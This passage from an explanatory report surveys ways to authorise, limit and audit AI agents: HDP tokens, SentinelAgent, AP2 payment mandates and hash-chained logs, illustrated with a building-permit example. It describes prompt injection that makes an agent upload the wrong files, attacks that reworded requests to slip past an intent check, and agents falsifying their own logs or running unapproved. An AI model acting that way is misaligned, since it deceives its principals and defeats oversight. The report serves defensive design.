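If someone later changes the time in hop 1, both S₁ and S₂ fail. Nobody can move the hops to another token either, because they include the original token's root signature.

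Before acting on the token, the recipient makes seven checks in order, and rejects it at the first failure:

1. It supports the version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature is valid.
4. The hops are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop signature is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the scope allows.
7. The session number matches the current session, so nobody can reuse the token in another one.

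These checks require only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time. Dalugoda puts the total time at under two milliseconds for a chain of ten hops, so delay is no reason to skip them.

#### What a token can pass and still be wrong

The signatures expose the removal of a hop only if a later hop remains, though Dalugoda lists removal among the changes they expose. Each signature covers only what came before it, so someone can delete the filing agent's hop from the end, and the shorter token will pass all seven checks. The city would need another copy of the full chain to notice the deletion.

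A more serious weakness of version 0.1 is that the issuer's key signs every hop. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop's signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. If the firm's server lists a calculation agent that never ran, the chain is still valid. Dalugoda planned for version 0.2 to give each agent its own key and let several people authorise something jointly, such as any two of three partners.

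HDP also leaves it to other software to compare the agent's actions with the scope. A token that authorizes an agent to "file the permit and pay up to $500" remains valid after the agent has paid $5,000. No check can establish whether a summary is true, either. If hidden instructions in a document make the filing agent upload the wrong drawings, and the agent records "submitted approved drawings", the issuer signs that summary and all seven checks pass. HDP is more useful against an injected action that bypasses the chain, because that action has no matching record, though someone still has to notice that the record is missing.

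A firm may not want every downstream agent to know the engineer's name, and HDP lets it strip the `principal` part from tokens it forwards. But the root signature covers that part and no longer verifies without it. The firm can avoid this by using an opaque code instead of a name, but then the city must ask the firm whom the code stands for.

Helixar has submitted the protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. As of March 2026, no working group had adopted it. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Dalugoda cites, found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

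### Enforcing scope while the agent runs

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system that blocks actions outside an agent's scope. A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, issues every token, and agents cannot sign their own. The service contains no language model, so it is not vulnerable to prompt injection. Before an agent can pass on authority, the service checks that the new scope is a subset of the old one and then signs the new token.

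Three checks then apply to the agent's work. Before the agent starts, a small language model and some keyword rules compare the stated subtask with the user's original request. While it runs, a proxy intercepts every call to another service and blocks any not on the agent's list. Afterwards, a third check blocks types of output that the scope doesn't permit.

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios from 13 areas of US federal government work. The three checks together stopped all 150 attacks and blocked no legitimate requests. With that sample, the 95% confidence interval allows for a true failure rate of up to 2.5%. The output check also used labels in a simulation, whereas a real system would have to inspect actual outputs.

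The intent check was much weaker by itself. Its language model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks off the shelf and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. But when attackers carefully reworded their requests, 20 of 23 got past the check. A computer can easily compare two lists of permitted actions, but it can't easily judge whether a task described in English still serves the user's purpose. Patil argues that no deterministic method can make that judgment without errors unless people write their requests in a formal language.

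An agent that gets past the intent check is still limited to the calls on its list. Each entry on the list specifies a type of request and an address, so the list can't separate calls that share both. The filing agent could not use the firm's payroll system. But a payment of $350 goes to the same address as one of $150, so the system needs a separate rule about amounts. The list would also allow the agent to upload Tuesday's drawings when it should have uploaded Monday's, because only the file is different.

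Tallam's five-plane architecture also checks actions while the agent runs. Besides allowing or blocking an action, it can pause it, refer it to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, postpone it or undo it. The $350 payment could go to the engineer for a decision instead of failing. In tests, the policy engine at the architecture's core narrowed authority correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. Tallam says the next step is to test the full system with live agents.

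SentinelAgent's results are the better evidence that run-time enforcement can stop an agent from exceeding its scope. They don't show whether the person at the start of the chain granted that scope, which depends on the first signature.

### Whose key signs at the root

Every later hop depends on the original grant, so it matters who could create one without the engineer.

| Design | Who signs the original grant | Who could create a grant in her name |
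|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Authorisation server | The server's operator, or anyone using her login |
| South and colleagues | The user | Anyone who can use her signing key |
| OIDC-A | Authorisation server, with separate signatures on steps optional | The server's operator, or anyone using her login |
| HDP 0.1 | The token's issuer | Anyone who can use the issuer's key |
| SentinelAgent | Delegation Authority Service | The service's operator, or anyone using her login |

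A token from a login server shows only that the agent was authorised during a session under the engineer's account, and an agent that controls her browser could have clicked "allow" itself. The city also has to trust the server's operator, which is often her employer. In that case, the employer would supply the main evidence in any later dispute with her over whether she approved the filing.

Her own signature on the delegation token would be stronger, because the firm could not produce it without her key. This holds only if she alone controls that key, for example by keeping her smartcard and PIN to herself.

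HDP 0.1 makes this hard to achieve. Any organisation can be an HDP issuer, and the issuer fills in the token's entry for the human. The engineer could act as her own issuer, but the key that signs the root must also sign every later hop, so she would have to approve each one or let software use her key while she is away. The second option is the loss of control that EU signature law is meant to prevent. Giving agents their own keys would solve this, because she could sign the root and then put her key away.

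A personal signature at the root of the chain also covers only the grant of authority. The engineer signs it before the agents start work, when the final drawings may not exist yet. It can prove that she let the planning agent submit drawings for this address until Friday. It takes separate evidence to show whether she approved the drawings that the filing agent uploaded on Thursday.

### NIST's agent identity project

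NIST has not yet settled on one of these designs. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The announcement of Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk on 10 November 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration as still planned.

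The August blog post, which drew on those responses, says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, and that organisations should build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, for narrowing authority as it passes along a chain. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

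NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, lists its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as "Soliciting Comments". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use "SI", short for superintelligence, in place of "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback continuously, with no deadline. It has not yet published a draft project description.

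NIST expects consumer agents to be harder to deal with than agents inside companies. A firm can register its own planning agent and decide what credentials it gets, but a city portal has little control over the agents that applicants bring.

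## How one approval is tied to particular actions and for how long

### Why a general grant does not show approval of one act

If a delegation token lets the engineer's planning agent submit drawings until Friday, it covers both Wednesday's and Thursday's drawings, so it can't show which set she approved.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that neither an agent's credential nor a delegation shows that a specific request is permissible, because that may also depend on the file, the circumstances, the time and the current version of the rules. Even checking the specific request doesn't show that the agent then carried out that request and not another one. They propose attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each request, which would show that the request satisfies a policy without revealing the private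 data behind it. Their proof of concept implements parts of this idea but does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request.

A request can also satisfy every rule without any human having approved it. A person's signature shows approval of an act only if it covers the act itself or limits that the act falls within. The most detailed public design that supports both kinds of signature comes from online shopping.

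### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and was still current in August. It added support for purchases that an agent completes while the buyer is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, now continues the protocol's development.

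AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. A shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The merchant sells it, a credential provider such as a digital wallet supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor handles the charge. The buyer gives approval on a trusted surface, a screen that all parties rely on to get informed consent.

A mandate is a signed record of what the buyer allows the agent to buy or pay. Each purchase needs two:

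- The **checkout mandate** goes to the merchant and shows that the agent may buy these items.
- The **payment mandate** goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, and shows that the agent may pay for this order.

Because the two are separate, the wallet can check the payment without learning what the buyer bought.

A mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one final order at one exact price. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price, and names the public key of the agent that may use it. The agent must complete an open mandate by signing a closed mandate for a specific order before anyone can charge the buyer.

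A hash ties the payment to the order. The merchant signs the final order, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed file:

- hash in the checkout mandate = hash in the payment mandate = SHA-256(signed order)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If anyone changes the price or the item, neither mandate matches the new order, so a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate to pay for something else.

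The hash could also reveal what the buyer ordered. Unless the signed file contains something unpredictable, a payment company could hash every likely order and look for a match. AP2 requires unpredictable content, but UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, points out that AP2 version 0.2 gives two inconsistent rules for including it.

### One purchase with the buyer present and absent

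The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of gold sneakers, women's size 9, that costs $199 from a shop called Demo Merchant. If the buyer is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the merchant signs an order for $199.
2. The agent picks a payment card from those the wallet offers, here one ending in 4242.
3. The agent writes the contents of the two closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
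4. The surface shows them to the buyer, who approves with, say, a fingerprint. The surface then signs both.
5. The agent gives the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the order it signed.
7. The processor checks that the payment mandate matches the order and takes $199.
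8. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

Now suppose the buyer wants the sneakers but expects to be in a meeting when they go on sale. She approves two open mandates beforehand. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these sneakers from Demo Merchant. The payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. It also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate so that nobody can use it for a different shopping task. Both mandates expire after an hour.

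When the sneakers go on sale, the merchant signs an order for $199, and the agent uses its own key to sign the two closed mandates, each of which contains the hash of the open mandate it completes. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. The wallet checks that $199 is within the limit and that the payee is allowed, and the merchant checks the item and the quantity. If a mandate contains a limit that the checking software doesn't recognise, the software must treat the check as failed. The merchant can also bring the buyer back to approve the final order herself.

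The difference between the two modes is easiest to see if the price changes after she approves:

| Final price | Buyer approved the $199 order | Buyer approved a $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| $195 | Needs a new approval | Goes through |
| $199 | Goes through | Goes through |
| $200 | Needs a new approval | Goes through |
| $205 | Needs a new approval | Fails |

The absent buyer accepts any result within her limits, including some she may not have thought about. The example payment mandate doesn't limit the choice of card, for instance, so the agent could charge a card other than the one she had in mind. AP2 does let her specify which cards the agent may use. She can also allow repeated purchases, such as one a month for a year, and set a budget for the total. The party checking purchases against a budget has to add up what the agent has already spent.

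### What the receipts can prove in a dispute

Suppose the buyer complains that she received the wrong sneakers. Each receipt records whether the order or payment succeeded, who issued the receipt and when, and the hash of the closed mandate it answers. AP2 requires whoever examines the dispute to:

1. verify the checkout mandate again, including any limits in an open mandate;
2. recompute the hash of the merchant's signed order;
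3. check that the merchant's receipt matches the closed checkout mandate;
4. verify the payment mandate against the hash of the same order;
5. check that the payment receipt matches the closed payment mandate.

If all five succeed, the merchant can't substitute a different order, and the buyer can't pass off an approval for $199 as one for $99. The examiner can compare the item in the signed order with the complaint, but these documents don't show which pair of shoes the merchant put in the box.

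According to AP2, mandates that pass these checks are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. If the buyer was absent, she saw only the limits, not the final order. AP2 leaves others to decide how long parties keep the documents, how an examiner obtains them and who bears the loss. A card network may have only the payment mandate, so it would need to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent.

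### Why a language model must not run the approval screen

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. A product page could carry such an attack, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the agent also ran the approval screen, it could show the buyer one pair for $199 and get her signature on an order for five. It might also produce the approval without showing her anything.

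AP2 therefore requires the trusted surface to run on deterministic code, with no language model involved. The surface may be part of the same app as the agent, but then the app's maker must keep the agent from accessing either the screen or the signing key.

This is close to the small trusted device that Schneier proposed, and it deals with the gap in EU law that lets an uncertified program display the document. But it protects only the last step, because the surface displays whatever the agent wrote in the mandate. If hidden text has caused the agent to write gold sneakers when the buyer asked for white ones, the surface will accurately show her the gold ones, and she has to notice the mistake herself.

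The surface must also show what it signs. In AP2's example of a request to a separate wallet app, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen and the contents of the mandates as two items. Both describe a pet rabbit for $150. If the wallet displayed the first item without comparing it with the second, the buyer could approve a rabbit for $150 but sign a mandate for something else.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, tested how far these protections go. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built a test system with five arrangements of agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one arrangement, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with ways to reduce them. The attacks didn't require forging a signature, and they conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the buyer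 wanted if someone has manipulated the agent's information beforehand. The tests show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial system.

### Three weak points in AP2

#### The agent's provider can sign for the buyer

AP2 has two ways of signing the buyer's approval. In one, an outside issuer gives her a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the shopping agent signs with its own key after she approves on its screen. With this second method, merchants and wallets keep a list of the agent providers they trust.

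The second way is simpler because the buyer doesn't need a credential in advance, but the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her approval. If she denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose agent made it. The example open mandates in AP2's documentation use a provider's key and don't name the buyer. In the completed purchase, the only link to a person is the card ending in 4242. Using an outside issuer makes the evidence more independent, but the merchant still has to trust that the issuer's surface really asks the buyer for approval.

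#### The agent has to police its own reuse of a mandate

The buyer in the example wants one pair of sneakers. Suppose her open mandate allows two shops, and the agent completes it once at each. Each shop sees a valid approval for one pair under $200, so she gets two pairs for $398.

AP2 forbids the shopping agent from using the mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Wallets, card networks and processors may refuse a second use, but AP2 does not require them to. Relying on the agent is odd, because the same protocol treats it as a potential attacker. As a partial remedy, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggest having deterministic code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. That works if the language model cannot alter or bypass the code, but a shop cannot check this from the mandate.

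The weakness is older than version 0.2. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan and colleagues had already pointed out that AP2 did not require the party checking a mandate to make sure it worked only once. The wallet is well placed to do this, because both payments in the example could go through it.

#### An agent cannot pass a mandate to another agent

An open mandate names one agent's key. If the engineer approved a $200 limit for her planning agent, the filing agent couldn't complete the mandate with its own key. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, though AP2's designers think the protocol could support it. The planning agent would have to make the payment itself or share its key, and sharing the key would hide which agent acted. A firm could combine AP2 with one of the delegation tokens built for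 longer chains, but it would have to work out how to connect the two itself.

### Looking up authority at the moment of payment

An AP2 mandate records what the buyer approved when she signed, but a company's circumstances can change before the payment. The finance director may have lost her authority, another agent may have spent the budget, or the supplier may have been added to a sanctions list.

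The Authority Protocol is meant to catch such changes. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe it for ChainIT, the identity and payments company they run. It applies to payments that people start as well as to those that agents propose. An agent can propose a payment but never has the account's credentials or the final power to pay. A separate, deterministic system goes through these steps:

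1. It writes the proposed payment in a fixed format, including the payee's account, the amount and the currency, and computes a hash.
2. It looks up the current version of the company's authority record, which lists who may approve what, up to which limits and with whose agreement. It also checks the grant that a person made to the agent.
3. It checks evidence about the payment, such as the supplier's identity and sanctions status. Each piece of evidence has its own maximum age.
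4. It reserves the amount, so that no other payment can use the same part of the budget.
5. If the payment is outside the agent's limits, it asks the people with authority to approve this exact hash, and then repeats the checks.
6. It issues a single-use credential for this payment, which lasts from seconds to minutes.
7. Software at the point of payment recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

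In the paper's example, Jane, the finance director of Acme, may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When a $3,800 invoice arrives from one of these suppliers, the agent proposes the payment and the system makes it without further human approval.

Later in the month, the agent has only $5,000 of its budget left and proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. Reserving $4,000 for the first payment leaves $1,000, so the second fails. If the system only checked the balance, both might pass, because each is below $5,000. A ledger outside the agent enforces this limit, whereas in AP2 a similar safeguard against reusing a one-off mandate depends largely on the agent.

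The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Jane and a second approver must both approve it. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved, the hash changes and her approval no longer counts. This would stop a common fraud in which a criminal swaps the account number on a genuine invoice. The agent's own limit is still $5,000 after the payment goes through.

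Blackburn and colleagues write that the person approves the instruction, "not a screen". The software does check the instruction, but a person can't tell from a hash which bank account it refers to. Jane still depends on a screen to show her what she is approving, so this design also needs something like AP2's trusted surface. Blackburn and colleagues do acknowledge that an authorised person can collude or be deceived about an invoice, and that a compromised agent can still use its own key.

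The paper reports no tests and its figures come from an invented scenario, so there is no evidence yet of how often the checks fail, how much delay they add, or how they perform with thousands of payments at once. Existing bank and card systems don't accept ChainIT's credential directly, so each would need an adapter or a separate approval step. AP2 has at least been attacked in a test system. The Authority Protocol handles changed authority and simultaneous spending better, but so far only as a written design.

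### Expiry, revocation and signatories who leave

#### How long an approval lasts

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. One of its examples is buying sneakers that go on sale at noon, for which an hour is enough. Another is buying two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they become available, which might take weeks. The longer the mandate lasts, the more likely the buyer is to have changed her mind or bought tickets elsewhere by the time the agent acts.

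The Authority Protocol separates how long an agent's authority lasts from how long an approval to pay lasts. A grant to an agent can last for months, but each payment needs a new credential that expires within minutes. An attacker would gain nothing by copying an old credential, but could still make payments within the agent's limits for as long as the grant lasted if they controlled the agent.

#### How a person withdraws approval

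AP2's documentation describes no standard way for a buyer to revoke a mandate before it expires and for the merchant to find out. It recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates and notify them of what it does. Deleting a mandate in the app stops an agent that is working properly, but not one that has kept a copy, which would still pass the merchant's checks.

Under the Authority Protocol, the system that approves the payment checks for revocation itself. It can check live or use a recent signed copy of the status list. The maximum age of the copy is the lower of two limits:

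- (current time − time of the copy) ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, company's own limit)

Suppose the risk level allows a copy of the grant's status to be up to 15 minutes old, but the company allows only 10. Jane revokes the agent's grant at 14:00. A copy made at 13:55 is acceptable until 14:05, so a routine payment at 14:04 would still go through. Large payments, irreversible payments and payments to new suppliers need a live check. The company therefore has to either accept a short delay in revocation or check every payment with the status service, in which case no payment can proceed while the service is down.

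#### What happens when the signatory changes jobs

When Jane leaves Acme, she remains accountable for the payments she approved there, but agents must stop using her authority for new ones. An AP2 mandate has no built-in connection to her job, so an agent could keep using one until it expired. A system that checks the company's authority record can stop the agent immediately, but only if somebody updates the record. If she leaves on Friday and an administrator doesn't remove her until Monday, the agent can keep making payments under her authority all weekend.

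Acme also has to decide what happens to the agent. If her successor, say Omar, inherits it automatically, he will be accountable for limits he never approved and may not know about. If the grant ends, suppliers may go unpaid. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent keep preparing payments, with a person approving each one, until Omar signs his own grant.

### A register of standing agents

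Somebody first has to know that the agent exists. An agent can run on a schedule for years after its creator has moved to another team. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes the problem as an agent that stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it. The paper cites a survey, run for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. Only one in five had a process for retiring them. The paper advises treating these figures as rough, and the vendor has an interest in the problem looking widespread.

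In October 2026 they proposed a register in which every agent has:

- a named owner;
- a one-line purpose, written by that owner;
- only the permissions that the purpose requires;
- an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

The monitoring system would record the agent's actions, because an agent that keeps its own record can falsify it. For the engineer's filing agent, the entry might read: "Files drawings I have approved for the Elm Street extension and pays the city's fees. Expires 31 March." Someone who found the agent running in April, or filing plans for another street, would know something was wrong and whom to ask.

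The paper compares this kind of approval to a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited authority and that its maker can revoke. The expiry date matters most when an owner leaves, because it stops the agent even if nobody notices that it is still running. But if the engineer leaves on 1 March, her agent could still run for 30 days with no owner at the firm. The firm could prevent this by connecting the register to its staff records, so that the agent pauses on the day she leaves.

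The paper proposes the register but reports no trial of it. The register would depend on staff registering their agents, and the survey suggests that many agents already run without approval. A company could enforce registration by refusing credentials to any agent that isn't on the list. Owners could also come to renew agents out of habit, extending forty in one sitting. An entry for the filing agent shows who is accountable for it in general, but not that she approved Thursday's upload.

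### Signing each act, a plan or a set of limits

A person can approve an agent's work at three levels of detail. These differ mainly in what the signatory can know when she signs:

| What she signs | Permit example | What she can know | What she can't know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act | "Upload these 40 sheets" | The exact files, amount and recipient | What happens afterwards |
| A plan | "Run the structural sums, upload the drawings, then pay the fee" | The steps and their order | The results of the sums, the final drawings and any surprises |
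| Limits | "File for this address until Friday and spend at most $500" | The range of things the agent may do | Which of them it will do |

**Signing each act** gives the strongest evidence, because the signature can cover the hash of the final files. It also lets the signatory refuse a specific act. But signing takes her time, and an agent that asks about everything saves her little work. Blackburn and colleagues argue that requiring a human to confirm every transaction would make delegation meaningless. Frequent requests also risk the superficial consent that Shi and DiFranzo describe.

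**Signing a plan** lets her object to the approach before the agent has done anything, for example if the plan is to file before the soil survey is back. But software can't easily tell whether a later action follows a plan written in English, as the weak results of SentinelAgent's intent check showed. Her signature is more useful if the plan includes details that software can compare with the agent's actions, such as a file's hash or an amount. If every step has such details, she is in effect signing a batch of acts. It would take experiments to learn how often people turn down plans compared with single commands.

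Signing limits takes the least of the signatory's time and works while she is away. She has to decide beforehand whether she would accept the worst result the limits allow. For a purchase, that may be all she needs to decide. A buyer who can afford to lose $200 on the wrong sneakers can reasonably sign a $200 limit. Her signature is good evidence that she accepted that risk, but poor evidence that she wanted a particular pair.

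A system can combine these levels. The Authority Protocol uses limits for routine payments and requires approval of the specific payment when it exceeds them. AP2 similarly lets a merchant call an absent buyer back for approval. Deciding which payments need specific approval is difficult because the amount is a crude measure of what deserves attention. A $150 fee paid for the wrong application, for example, could delay the house extension by months.

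The engineer can approve fees in advance by setting a limit, such as any correct city fee below $500. Limits work much less well for her drawings, because she can't approve in advance whatever beam the calculation agent chooses, and a rule about minimum sizes would cover only the errors she had thought of. She needs to sign the final drawing files after the last calculation and before the filing agent uploads them.

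## How logs show afterwards who authorised what

The engineer's signature on the final drawings helps the city only if someone can find it two months later, when the plan checker notices the undersized beam. By then the agents have finished their work and the engineer may not remember which version she signed, so an investigator has to work from the logs.

### What a log entry needs

A log entry needs seven pieces of information to lead a later reader from an act back to a person. For the upload of the drawings, they might be:

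| Information | Permit example |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Filing agent 2.3, plus the name and version of its model |
| Approval relied on | A link to the engineer's signature over these files |
| Inputs seen | Hashes of the drawings and of the portal page that the agent read |
| Policy decision | Allowed by version 3 of the upload rule |
| Exact action | Upload the file with this hash to this permit application |
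| Result | Accepted, with the portal's receipt number |
| Time | Thursday, 14:12:07 |

Each log entry should record the model's version, because a firm can replace the model without renaming the agent. The entry should link to the signed record of the approval, since a name alone could come from an account setting. It should record the action and the result in separate fields, because a request can fail, or succeed after the agent has stopped waiting for an answer.

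Tallam argues that a log entry listing only the acting agent can't show whose authority the agent used, so the five-plane architecture records the whole delegation chain. It also records which policy clauses produced the decision and whether each control carried it out. Because the policy engine is deterministic, an investigator can run the same rules on the recorded request and should get the same decision. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help an investigator find a document with hidden instructions.

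### Why the agent should not keep its own log

Hidden instructions can make an agent falsify its own record, as in the HDP example. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore keeps the store of records separate from the agent. The paper argues that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring but can't provide non-repudiation to an outside party.

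The recorder can be a proxy that every outgoing request passes through. It logs the request itself, however the agent describes it, and the agent has no permission to edit earlier entries. This works only if the agent has no other route to the portal. The receiving service can keep a second record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want services to log each request as it arrives, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts in which the receiver attests to the agent's action.

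If the firm runs the recorder too, it would again supply the main evidence in any dispute with the engineer. The city's record would then be better evidence, because the firm can't edit it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash chain links the entries of a log, so that a change to one of them shows up later. It serves a similar purpose to the numbered pages of a notary's bound journal. For each entry, the recorder computes a value h from the previous value and the new entry:

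- h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

H is a hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value h(0). In a toy version that is easy to work by hand, H(a, b) is the remainder after dividing 31 × a + b by 97, and h(0) is 0. The three entries are 40 sheets signed, 40 sheets uploaded and a fee of $350.

- h(1): 31 × 0 + 40 = 40, remainder 40
- h(2): 31 × 40 + 40 = 1,280, remainder 19
- h(3): 31 × 19 + 350 = 939, remainder 66

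Suppose someone now changes the second entry to 39 sheets. The calculation gives 18 instead of the stored 19, so the check fails. If they replace the 19 with 18, the next check fails, because 31 × 18 + 350 = 908, which leaves a remainder of 35 instead of the stored 66. But if they also replace the 66 with 35, the whole log passes, and only someone who had kept a copy of the 66 could detect the change. Recomputing the later values is just as easy with a real hash function.

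If the recorder signs each value in the chain, an outsider can no longer recompute it unnoticed. Whoever holds the signing key still can, by changing an entry, recalculating every later value and signing again. If the key is on the firm's server, the firm can rewrite the permit's history and produce a log that shows no errors when checked.

Like HDP's hop signatures, a bare chain also can't reveal the removal of its last record, because nothing comes after it. Tallam deleted one record at random from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions and missed those at the end. Adding a signed statement of the chain's latest value raised detection to 100%. The 88.2% would be higher for longer logs, because the last record is a smaller share of them. It is also a poor guide to deliberate tampering, because someone hiding the payment that an agent has just made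 would delete the last record every time.

### Evidence that the firm cannot rewrite

#### Timestamps and copies

The recorder can send the chain's latest value to an outside timestamp service every hour. The timestamp proves that this version of the log existed by then. If the firm rewrites Thursday's entries on Friday, it can't get a Thursday timestamp for the new version. The firm could still change entries made since the last timestamp, or have two versions timestamped on Thursday and later produce whichever suits it.

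Giving the hourly value to another party makes the second trick harder. If the city received 66 on Thursday, the firm can't later present a log that ends in 35. The city can hold this value without seeing the log entries. It helps if the other party's interests differ from the firm's, which may not be true of the firm's own cloud provider.

#### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the latest value of a hash chain, the city would need every entry after it, including those about other clients. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries:

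- a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)
- left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)
- root = H(left, right)

Suppose the city already has the root and wants to check entry 3. The firm sends the entry with two hashes, d and left. The city computes c from the entry, right from c and d, and the root from left and right. If the result matches the root it holds, entry 3 was in the log.

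Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is in it, so a log of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries needs about 20 hashes per proof. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the other entries stay private.

The root needs the same outside protection as the latest value of a chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record. Its operator must show every reader the same history. They suggest that anyone worried about a compromised operator register the records with several and check that the logs agree.

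### Reconstructing the permit from its log

The firm's policy is that the engineer must sign the exact drawings before an agent uploads them. Its software has a weaker rule, version 3, which checks only which agent is uploading and for which address. An investigator collects these entries for Thursday, with file hashes cut to four characters:

| Time | Who recorded it | What happened | Authority or approval |
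|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Firm | Engineer lets the planning agent file drawings and spend up to $500 | Her signature on the grant |
| 13:10 | Firm | Calculation agent returns drawings 7c1e | Planning agent's request |
| 13:40 | Signing service | Engineer signs drawings 7c1e | Her signature on the files |
| 13:55 | Firm | Calculation agent runs again and returns drawings e09a, with a smaller beam | Planning agent's request |
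| 14:00 | Firm | Planning agent lets the filing agent upload drawings and spend up to $200 | Engineer's grant |
| 14:12 | Firm | Rule 3 allows the filing agent to upload e09a | Planning agent's grant, but no approval of e09a |
| 14:12 | City | Portal receives e09a | Filing agent's token |
| 14:20 | Firm | Filing agent tries to pay $350 and the policy engine refuses | Planning agent's grant, limit $200 |
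| 14:24 | Firm | Planning agent raises the limit to $350 and the payment goes through | Engineer's grant, limit $500 |

The $350 fee traces back to the engineer's $500 grant, but her signature does not cover the sheets with the smaller beam. She signed version 7c1e of the drawings, and the city received version e09a. The firm can't easily dispute this, because the signing service and the city keep their own records. The investigator can also see that rule 3 allowed the upload without a signature check, and can ask who wrote that rule.

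Proving that she never approved e09a is harder. She might have agreed by phone, or the recorder might have been down for a minute. An unbroken chain, checked against an outside copy, shows that nobody removed an entry the copy covers, but not that the recorder captured everything. Tallam therefore requires a log to distinguish a missing record from a period in which nothing happened. The investigator could ask the signing service for a list of her signatures. If the service numbers them, and Thursday's numbers have no gap and none is for e09a, then she didn't sign those drawings through that service, though she could still have approved them another way.

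The investigator may not be able to tell from the log why the calculation agent made the beam smaller. If the firm kept the agent's input files, the investigator can use their hashes to confirm that the agent read these files, then search them for an error or hidden instructions. That search is impossible if the firm kept only the hashes. The 13:40 entry also can't show whether the engineer looked at the beam in the version she did sign.

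An investigator with only some of the records can still narrow down what happened. If the firm lost its afternoon entries, for example, the city's record would still show which drawings arrived. In Tallam's tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstructions from partial records never ruled out an action that had happened, and adding records only narrowed the possibilities. Real logs will often be messier, especially if several firms keep them in different formats.

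### Two drafts for a common log format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and a draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are both Internet-Drafts on agent logs, which means they are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and publication doesn't imply IETF endorsement. Each version expires within six months and, according to its standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif's March version expired on 29 September 2026, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's May version expired on 19 November.

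| | Agent Audit Trail | Auditing architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What it defines | A detailed format for each entry | Roles and types of record, with exact formats left for later |
| Who makes the records | The agent | The user, the agent and the receiving service |
| How it records a person's approval | No mandatory field | As an interaction with the user or a change in the agent's authority |
| Protection against tampering | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Transparency log, with optional evidence about the software that made the record |

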